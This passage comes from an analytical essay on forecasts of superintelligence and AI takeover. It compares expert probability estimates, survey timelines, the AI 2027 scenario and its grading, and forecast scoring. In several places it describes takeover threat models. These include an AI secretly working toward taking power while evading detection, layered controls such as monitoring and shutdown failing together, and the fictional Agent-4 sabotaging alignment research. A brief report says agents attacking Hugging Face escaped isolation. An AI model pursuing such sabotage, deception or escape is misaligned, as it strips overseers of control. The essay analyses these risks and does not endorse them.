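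His estimate probably rose between September and November, since he described new evidence and said it had moved him. But the lectures give no unconditional number to compare with 15%. Setting 15% against the coin flip exaggerates the change, because the first figure allows for companies and governments being careful and the second assumes they are not.

### Other people's figures

Newspapers often list such estimates together as if they answered one question. Hinton's best-known figure, 10–20%, is often quoted without a time period, sometimes as the risk of extinction and sometimes as the risk of takeover. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor. He was responding to Hubinger's figure, which does have a time period. The last column of the table below gives, where possible, the constant yearly risk that would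 produce each estimate.

| Person | Event | Period | Condition | Figure | Equivalent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Extinction or takeover | Often none | None | 10–20% | Unknown |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None | Over 10% | Over 1% |
| Tegmark | Loss of control | A few decades (here 30 years) | Unfettered race | Over 50% | Over 2.3% |
| Christiano (September) | Irreversible loss of control | Three years | None | 15% | 5.3% |

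Tegmark's total probability is the largest, but Christiano's estimate implies more than twice as much risk per year as Tegmark's minimum, even without assuming a race. Tegmark said "way above" 50%, so his annual risk could be closer to Christiano's.

Hubinger and Christiano might not disagree. If half of all takeovers killed everyone, Christiano's 15% would imply a 7.5% chance of extinction from takeovers in the first three years, and the next seven years could easily bring the total above 10%. If takeovers rarely killed everyone, Hubinger would have to think takeovers much more likely than Christiano does. We can't tell from either number how often they think a takeover would kill everyone.

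Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out, as Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports. He thinks AI could still worsen serious dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. His view on extinction contradicts Hubinger more directly than it does Christiano, whose definition of takeover leaves open whether people survive.

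### Whether the numbers mean anything

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that Hinton's figure is "not grounded on science". If he means that nobody measured it, he is right, and Christiano says the same about his own figures. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but there are no such records for superintelligences. As the invented example shows, a forecaster can reach 4% or 31% without making an identifiable error.

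The usual reply is that decisions need some estimate, even a bad one. A government that lets development continue is treating the risk as small enough to accept, and it has no better scientific grounds for a figure near zero than Hinton has for 10%. That assumption is harder to examine if the government doesn't state a number.

A rough estimate of the risk can also be enough to decide whether to delay. Suppose a one-year delay would cut the risk of takeover by a quarter, and a government thinks a takeover would be 1,000 times as bad as the delay. The delay is then worthwhile if the risk is above 0.4%. The government would not need to know whether Christiano's true figure was 4% or 10%, but it would need reasons to think the delay would work. If the delay cut the risk by only a hundredth of its size, the threshold would be 10%, and the difference between his September and November figures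 would determine the decision.

Huang's objection is stronger against the precision of the numbers than against using them at all, partly because events will do little to correct them. Someone who thinks 4% and 10% are equally likely to be the right estimate for the coming year should, if the year passes without a takeover, favour the lower figure by only 52 to 48. Christiano's one-third chance of superintelligence is easier to check. If it and a sceptic's 1% were thought equally likely to be right, a year without superintelligence would favour the sceptic by about 60 to 40, provided companies do not slow down.

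## Why many forecasters and researchers expect later dates

Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one-third, far higher than larger groups of experts do. In the biggest surveys, the typical date for human-level AI falls in the 2040s or later. Some of the gap is real disagreement about AI, and some comes from how the questions were worded, who was asked and the month in which they answered.

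### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of forecasting world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the vast majority of the panel's early forecasts predicted much slower progress than company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

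Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* required an AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system also had to be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

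The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. News reports that quote 2050 usually omit the condition. Including the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century moves the experts' median to about 2057. By then the conditional chance is about 62.5%, halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, and 80% of 62.5% is 50%.

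This is a demanding standard. An AI that surpassed every human at AI research and hacking but managed a sales team badly would not meet it, and neither would a model that a company kept for its own use. Barnett's deadline, the first model able to automate AI research, could therefore pass decades before the panel's date. The panellists were also predicting one another's opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks most colleagues will take five years to agree that it has arrived, should answer 2045. Comments on *Introducing LEAP* record that the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its account of another question that asked panellists to predict the panel's verdict, after the blogger titotal and others objected to how it had presented the answers.

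The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon are easier to check. The median expert expected an AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. For the end of 2026, the experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the growth they expected by December had already happened. The experts' two medians imply that the horizon would double only every two and a half to three years after 2026, compared with every few months recently.

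AI may already have reached the eight-hour mark. According to press reports in November, GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of about a working week. If its 80% horizon is a fifth as long, roughly the ratio for Mythos Preview, then the 80% horizon was close to eight hours in September 2026. METR used different tasks for the two models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the experts' forecast was several years too late.

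#### Catastrophe and loss of control

In its next survey, from May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

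| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid scenario assumes that powerful AI arrives as soon as Christiano fears, and that it has physical skills his argument does not need. Even then, the median expert puts the chance of mass death by 2050 at 5%, while Christiano gave a 20–30% chance of a takeover. Some of the gap could come from takeovers that leave most people alive, which the institute's question does not cover. But many experts also seem to think powerful AI is less dangerous than he does, apart from any disagreement about when it will arrive. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to make governments impose protections before a larger one happened. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050.

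Neither survey's main results include a date for losing control, and hardly any other panel asks for one. For *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT researchers asked 272 experts about harm over the next five years. In 18 of 24 areas of risk, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. The areas include discrimination, fraud and weapons as well as AI pursuing unintended goals, so high figures for most of them are weak evidence about the likelihood of takeover.

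### AI Impacts' survey

In September 2026 AI Impacts published the fourth round of a survey it began in 2016. It had invited researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

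The researchers gave their views in December 2024, two years ago, and AI Impacts published them 21 months later. The longest time horizon METR had measured by that December was o1's, at about 40 minutes, or one-sixtieth of a 40-hour working week.

When AI Impacts asked instead when people could automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job too, so a gap of 56 years is hard to justify. AI Impacts does not know why it is so large, though differences in definition and format probably explain part of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a larger gap of about 69 years in the 2023 survey. If rewording a question can move the answer by half a century, 2042 cannot be a precise measure of what researchers believe.

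AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting two points instead of a single median. It summarizes the experts as giving a 20% chance that full automation of tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103.

Researchers who expect later dates may still worry about the outcome. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a median probability of 10% to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. About a quarter of them put it at 25% or more. The question set no deadline, so the answers could refer to a catastrophe in 2035 or in 2150.

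### Why the dates differ

A much more recent survey produced much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers from October 1 to 9, 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a far less demanding definition than the Forecasting Research Institute's.

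| Respondents | Answered | Event | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Its superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | People could automate every occupation | 2098 |
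| Cybernews' researchers | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of tasks | In three to five years |

Different definitions could explain much of the gap between the Cybernews date and the others. Almost a quarter of the Cybernews respondents thought AGI had already arrived, but no AI yet beats top professionals in every office job.

#### Assumptions about a slowdown

AI Impacts told its respondents to assume scientific work would continue without major disruption. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question had no such condition, so its experts had to allow for wars, shortages and government bans. People with short timelines often assume nobody stops development. Some of the disagreement would disappear if everyone answered under the same assumption, though nobody has measured how much.

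#### Selection

People who answer a survey may not be typical of the experts it is meant to represent. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied. AI Impacts thinks staff at frontier companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where it recruited. Company researchers mostly see a clearer path to automated research than academics do, so under-representing them would make the survey's dates too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may instead over-represent people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, which would make the dates too early.

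Warnings from inside the companies come from an even less random sample. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, published interviews with 12 current and former staff of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety teams were over-represented. MIT's panel has a similar problem, since its members qualified through work in AI research, governance or safety and usually rated only the risks they knew about, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They may be the best judges of those risks, but people who consider a risk trivial rarely spend years studying it,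 so the panel probably includes few of them.

#### Past rates of change

Forecasters who expect later dates often start from how quickly past technologies changed the world. In a pilot study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting specialists and 8% among superforecasters. In scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%.

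This caution is reasonable, because people have predicted many technological revolutions that took decades or never came. But METR's time-horizon trend is also a past rate of change. Forecasters who extrapolate from it get earlier dates than those who extrapolate from the spread of electricity or computers, because they disagree about which past trend is the right guide.

#### Recent evidence

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts answered before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. In 2025 the panel's median expert had given a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In September 2026, according to the forecasting blog Telling the Future, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes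 problem. If the solution is correct, something many experts doubted would happen by 2040 happened about a year after the forecast.

Respondents who had seen this might have given earlier dates, but perhaps only slightly earlier. In the summer of 2025, the institute's panel had also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. Nine months later, the experts' average had risen only from 7.86 to 8.06. They may have already expected rapid progress, or they may be slow to change their minds. Todd (2026) favours the second explanation in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finding that experts and especially superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress.

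### Whether language models are enough

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. These models learn mainly by predicting text, which he thinks contains too little information about the physical world. A child learns how objects move by watching and touching them, long before learning to read. He thinks an intelligent system needs an internal model of the world in which it can test actions before taking them. He believes human-level AI is possible but expects it to require a different design.

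LeCun has also made a mathematical argument about mistakes. A language model writes one fragment of text at a time. If each fragment has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, then after n fragments

chance of a correct answer = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of making no errors is 37% after 1,000 fragments and less than 1% after 5,000. By this argument, long tasks should be almost impossible.

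Results since 2023 are hard to reconcile with the formula unless the error rate has fallen enormously. METR's 50% horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. One likely reason is that models now notice and correct many of their mistakes. If a model repairs 99% of its errors, the effective error rate in the example falls to one in 100,000, and the chance of a correct answer after 5,000 fragments rises to 95%. Developers also now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train models, not only on text prediction.

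LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better. Capable robots are still rare, and the time horizons METR measured outside software vary widely. But AI does not need to understand the physical world well to do AI research, since most of the work happens on computers. If language models become good enough researchers, they could discover the design that LeCun thinks is missing. His argument implies a late date only if language models fail to find that design or if finding it takes a long time.

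Many researchers share his doubt but not his late date. In the Cybernews survey, 52% of respondents thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said it already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have given both answers.

### Whether unreliable AI can be dangerous

Marcus's complaint that a 50% success rate is a low bar is part of his broader criticism of neural networks, the technology behind language models. He has argued for decades that they generalise poorly to situations unlike their training examples. If he is right, more training would make mistakes rarer but not eliminate them, and users could not predict where the next one would occur. He wants developers to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

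*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fast AI is improving at text-based tasks from ordinary jobs, using more than 60,000 assessments by experienced workers. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the authors expect success rates of 88–97% on most such tasks by 2030, though only at "minimally sufficient quality".

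A simple extrapolation from the first two figures gives a similar result. The failure rate fell from about 40% to 30%, or by a quarter, in 15 months. If it keeps falling by a quarter every 15 months, it will be about 9% at the end of 2030 and will not reach 1% until about 2040. For an employer who needs 99% reliability, Marcus's scepticism could be justified even if METR's 50% horizon rises rapidly. OpenAI's internal results fit the same pattern, since the horizon grew much faster at 50% success than at 80%.

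Whether this unreliability makes AI safer depends on what happens after a failure. An agent that succeeds half the time and can try ten times, with independent results, has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. Hackers often work this way, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to be as reliable as an employee. A secret attempt to take power is different, because a single mistake might reveal it. If the plan needed 20 steps and the AI had a 95% chance of completing each one undetected, it would succeed only 36% of the time. Marcus's argument is therefore a better reason to expect warnings before a takeover than to expect no serious harm.

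### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt them, each of which has its own delays. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had reorganised their buildings and work to suit them. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to be slow to adopt software whose errors could kill a patient or lose money.

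The strongest objection is that a feedback loop needs adoption in only one industry. AI companies don't have patients to protect, and they have already adopted AI for their own research faster than hospitals could. Slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent them from building a superintelligence, but it would limit how many power plants, weapons and government offices AI could control at the time. That limit matters if a takeover requires more than intelligence.

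Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that control fails at a single threshold. People can limit what an AI has permission to do, monitor it, audit its work, require human approval for important actions, and install separate systems that shut it down. One of these protections can fail without the others failing. They add that a future AI would face people who are more capable than today's because they use AI tools themselves.

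Christiano, by contrast, expects such protections to fail together against a much more capable AI. In July's attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI failed to keep the agents isolated, but people regained control. This outcome is consistent with either view.

In October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor reissued their argument against using probabilities of extinction in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), they say that such numbers make vague intuitions look like measurements. They do not oppose forecasting, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Their objection is partly about democracy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that "an expert guessed 10%" is not one. But Christiano gives reasons for his figures, and a government could explain those reasons to the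 public without using the figures. The objection that such numbers are unreliable applies equally to the panel's 0.08%, which was not produced by a validated method either.

### From AGI to the point of no return

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, estimates separately when AGI will arrive and how long several later developments would then take. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no international pause and no catastrophe such as a nuclear war.

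| Years after AGI until | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 | 10 | – |
| AI is clearly smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| AI with its own labs and factories could make a century of technological progress in a year | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Humans pass the point of no return | 3 | 10 | 50 |

His point of no return is the moment when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The AI might be able to eliminate them at once, or it might control so much of the government and economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course. He thinks this probably requires either widespread superhuman AI or a much stronger superintelligence that has spread less.

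Alexander's median estimate for AI adoption is ten years, partly because personal computers took about 20 years to spread through workplaces and AI has so far spread faster. Regulation could slow adoption, but AI could do much of the work of installing itself, while companies adopting computers had to hire specialists. He expects AI to surpass the top geniuses before AGI has finished spreading, so he accepts that adoption is slow but does not conclude that superintelligence is far away. A superhumanly persuasive AI could make the point of no return come earlier by convincing people not to stop it.

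He calls his estimate of this gap "hand-wavey". In his most likely scenario, the point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s, but his full set of probabilities covers a much wider range. The two columns below combine his dates for AGI with his gaps under opposite assumptions, interpolating between his figures where necessary.

| Point of no return | If the gap is unrelated to AGI's date | If an early AGI always means a short gap |
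|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2030 | About 8% | 25% |
| Chance by the end of 2044 | About a third | 50% |
| Median | Around 2060 | 2044 |

Alexander's reasoning supports some connection between an early AGI and a faster arrival of superintelligence, because he names AI improving itself as a reason for both. He is unsure how strong that effect will be. Shortages of computing power could make it fade, or progress could become extremely fast. This uncertainty alone could triple his estimated chance of a point of no return by 2030.

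Passing that point would not necessarily end in disaster. He estimates a 20% chance that, given companies' current safety efforts, the first AIs to pass it would want to eliminate humanity. Combined with the table, this gives a 2–5% chance that humans are at the mercy of such an AI by the end of 2030.

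## How earlier dates have fared, and what a missed date costs

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Nobody did, and Vinge's thirty-year forecast ran out in 2023. Forecasters have also been wrong in the other direction, when AI reached a milestone long before they expected. *AI 2027* is a recent forecast with an unusually full record, because its authors made many checkable predictions, graded them in public and published each change of mind.

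### What *AI 2027* predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own research while a Chinese rival steals one of its models and tries to catch up. In the version where nobody slows down, superintelligence arrives nine months after AI takes over coding.

| Milestone | Date in the story |
|---|---|
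| AI does the job of the best human coder, faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| AI does the same for all the mental work of AI research | August 2027 |
| AI is vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 |
| AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

AI 2027 places the decisive choice in October 2027. OpenBrain's safety team has found signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging alignment research, and a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times. A committee of executives and government officials must then decide whether to stop using the model. The evidence is circumstantial, and the Chinese rival is only two months behind. Stopping Agent-4 would also mean switching off the system that runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity. The scenario has two endings, one in which the company races on and one in which it slows down and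 people stay in control.

AI 2027 described its forecast for 2025 and 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because that part mostly extended existing trends. It said events in 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster, so that year of the story could take as long as five years or as little as ten weeks.

*AI 2027* is named for the year its authors considered most likely for AGI, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began writing in January 2024 but had slipped to 2028 by publication, and Lifland's was 2031. The group considered setting the story a year later but decided that the rewriting would take a lot of time and change little. In May 2025 Kokotajlo told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that his guess was now "more like 2028". Douthat welcomed "an extra year of human civilization" (*An Interview with the Herald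 of the Apocalypse*, 2025).

Few readers probably noticed the difference, because the authors added a note about it to the introduction only in November 2025, seven months after publication. Even the summary of Luisa Rodriguez's long, sympathetic podcast interview gives Kokotajlo's median at publication as 2027.

### How the authors' dates moved

The AI Futures Project has listed both men's median dates for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The oldest entries are reconstructions. Kokotajlo's 2018 figure, for example, is based on the 30% chance he gave of human-level AI by 2040.

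| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

In the September 2025 interview, Kokotajlo said his date was moving later because the group had improved its model and METR had published two studies. One was the original time-horizon study, which gave him a steady trend to extrapolate. In the other, experienced programmers working on large, established codebases took longer with AI assistance than without it, although they believed it had made them faster. This gave him a reason to discount what he had been hearing from company staff, who said AI was speeding them up a great deal.

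Around the start of 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for superintelligence to 2034, but that date came from Lifland's settings (see the background section). Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. A reader who compared 2034 with the 2027 in the scenario's title would have inferred a shift of seven years.

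The dates then moved earlier. In April 2026 AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved both slightly earlier. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making coding twice as fast, that this gain was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. Those guesses alone give a date of about May 2028.

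In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the group published another update. The blogger thezvi disagrees with it in *Quickly, There's No Time* and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, which implies that the group's own figure is higher. In the original story that milestone arrives in August 2027, so after 19 months of revisions the forecast seems to have moved most of the way back to its original date. But since August the group has assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates no longer allow for governments or companies slowing it down.

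### Grading the scenario

Kokotajlo wrote a rougher scenario in August 2021, and *AI 2027* credits him with foreseeing chip export controls, $100 million training runs and models that reason step by step, all more than a year before ChatGPT. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) assessed the newer scenario more systematically, comparing how fast each measurable quantity changed in reality with how fast it changed in the story. If a quantity doubles twice in a year in the story and once in reality, its pace is 50%.

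In February 2026 they put the overall pace at roughly 65%. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they thought what AI can do matters more than how many chips it has. This gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August. By August they had dropped some older predictions and changed how they graded others, so we can't conclude from the increase alone that AI sped up.

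A pace gives a new date by simple division:

actual date = April 2025 + (months since April 2025 in the story ÷ pace)

The story's intelligence explosion starts at the beginning of 2027, after 21 months, and ends at the end of that year, after 33.

| Pace | Explosion starts | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

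In February the authors expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years. Allowing for this slower growth changed the dates in the 65% row to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The division assumes that events will continue at three quarters of the scenario's pace in its third year, as they did in the first two. But the first two years extend trends that already existed, while the third depends on AI greatly accelerating research, so getting the first two years roughly right is weak evidence that the third will be right.

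Individual grades are uncertain too. The AI Futures Project says it overestimated how much AI was helping researchers at the start of 2025. Progress since then looks slow partly because that starting estimate was too high, so the grade is arguably too harsh. Naam thinks the comparison makes the scenario look more accurate than it is, because on OpenAI's real research tasks the 80% time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than it does in the scenario.

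Most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 held up. AI agents that could book travel appeared but did not attract many users, while coding agents quietly changed how programmers worked. The authors did worse on politics and competition. They had predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but by early 2026 they thought the real lead was between zero and two months. In their scenario, China merges its AI projects in mid-2026, but by August they had seen no sign of this. They call their forecast of how much the public would care about AI their biggest error, though they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it.

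A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* raises a more basic problem, which is that nobody can yet grade the scenario's predictions about alignment the way they can grade those about revenue and benchmark scores. The scenario ends in disaster because a company trains a model that secretly works against it and fails to prove this in time. Two years of accurate predictions about chips and coding leave that claim almost untested.

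### Forecasts that were too late

Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, uses this as one of several cases in which AI surprised careful forecasters. The page picks cases that suit its argument, and a sceptic's list would begin with Good's prediction. But the superforecasters' error was large, and they have better forecasting records than most experts.

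The same page tracks the forecasts of Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In 2021 users expected the first truly general AI in 2049, 28 years away. In 2022 they expected it in 2037, and in 2023 they expected it in 2033, 10 years away. The date has hardly moved since. In late July 2026 Metaculus showed October 2032 for its "first general AI system".

A forecaster who expects the next results to move her date in a particular direction should move it now. Two large moves in a row in the same direction therefore suggest that the Metaculus crowd reacted too slowly in 2021 and 2022. Its forecast has changed little since 2023, which could mean that the crowd has caught up or that evidence for earlier and later dates has cancelled out.

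In Cotra's earlier forecast of powerful AI, a single number produced an error of this kind. According to a review by Scott Alexander, quoted in another comment on the grading, she predicted the growth in spending on AI and the falling price of computing fairly well. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, based mainly on one study of an old image-recognition task, and Alexander puts the true rate at 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become about 4 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second. She had said she was least sure of this part of the forecast, and had rounded the figure down.

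### Scoring a dated probability

A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of superintelligence by a certain date has not been proved wrong if the date passes without it. The usual way to mark such a forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if there is no superintelligence by the date and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if there is. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad scores 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

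The rule rewards people for stating what they believe. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 20% can expect an average score of 0.16 if she says so. If she says 0% to avoid looking foolish, she can expect a worse 0.20, because one time in five she would score 1.

One result is weak evidence of who has the better judgement, however, as the comparison of Christiano's one-year figures showed. Suppose one person gives a takeover a 5% chance each year and another gives it 15%. After a quiet year they score 0.0025 and 0.0225, but the first thought a quiet year 95% likely and the second 85%, so the odds on which of them is right move only from even to 53 to 47 in favour of the first. It would take ten quiet years to make those odds 3 to 1, and 27 to make them 20 to 1. A takeover in the first year would move the odds from even to 3 to 1 in favour of the second person, but too late for anyone to use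 that evidence.

For this reason forecasters try to commit to predictions about nearer and more frequent events. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that asked people to predict one year of AI progress, partly to test the outlook behind *AI 2027*. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for naming a date, but criticises it for not defining the prediction precisely or saying what should happen before then. Redwood had to supply its own definition, and put the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6%.

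Some of the forecasts that matter most for policy are very hard to score. A forecast that assumes development at full speed no longer applies if a company pauses training for safety reasons, and people will argue about whether a two-week pause counts. Forecasts of a point of no return are even harder to score, because that point may pass without anyone noticing. In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2030. When 2030 arrives, he and his critics may still disagree about whether the point has passed.

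### The crying-wolf argument

Critics of near dates fear that false alarms will lead people to ignore a later warning that is correct. Most people cannot judge the technical evidence, so they judge the person giving the warning by how earlier warnings turned out. If 2027 passes without the events Kokotajlo predicted, they will trust him less, and they may also trust the next researcher less, even one who has better evidence and never endorsed his date.

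Marcus describes other harms in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, which he wrote in November 2025, after Kokotajlo had said that progress was slower than in the scenario. He thinks the scenario shaped American policy and investment around an idea that nobody had properly analysed. He also thinks it advertised the companies it warned about, because investors give more money to a company that might be close to AGI. These harms come from people believing a near date, so they would occur even if nobody were later blamed for the mistake.

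Marcus also wrote that AGI is not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was". That forecast also has a deadline, January 2029, and is much more confident than Kokotajlo's. He was more careful in his first review of the scenario, where he gave it some very small probability.

#### A probability reported as a prophecy

Defenders reply that *AI 2027* gave a most likely year, with stated uncertainty, rather than a promise about 2027, and that journalists turned this into a prediction. Anyone who warns honestly about an unlikely danger will usually seem to have been wrong. If five people warn of five unrelated dangers, each with a true chance of 15%, there is a 44% chance that none happens. People who stop listening after five false alarms would often be ignoring people who had judged every risk correctly.

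The authors bear some of the blame, because *AI 2027* has a year in its title and tells its story month by month, which makes any forecast feel more certain than it is. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to come true, but that he sees value in working through a specific story even if that story is unlikely. The detail that misled people probably also drew readers' attention, which benefited the authors.

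#### Waiting for certainty

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that people who wait until they know the date will wait too long. When the physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. In 1903 the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years to develop, and the Wright brothers flew about two months later. If AI can cross the threshold just as abruptly, governments may run out of time before experts are sure.

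This is a good argument for warning early, but it does not require a near date. Szilard gave no date, and the government eventually acted. The website does not name a year for superintelligence either, and says that nobody knows it. A warning without a date cannot be proved wrong, but it does not help an official decide whether to act this year or leave the matter to a successor. As long as people quote it in full, a probability such as 15% within three years is more useful to that official, and one quiet year cannot refute it.

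#### Revising in both directions

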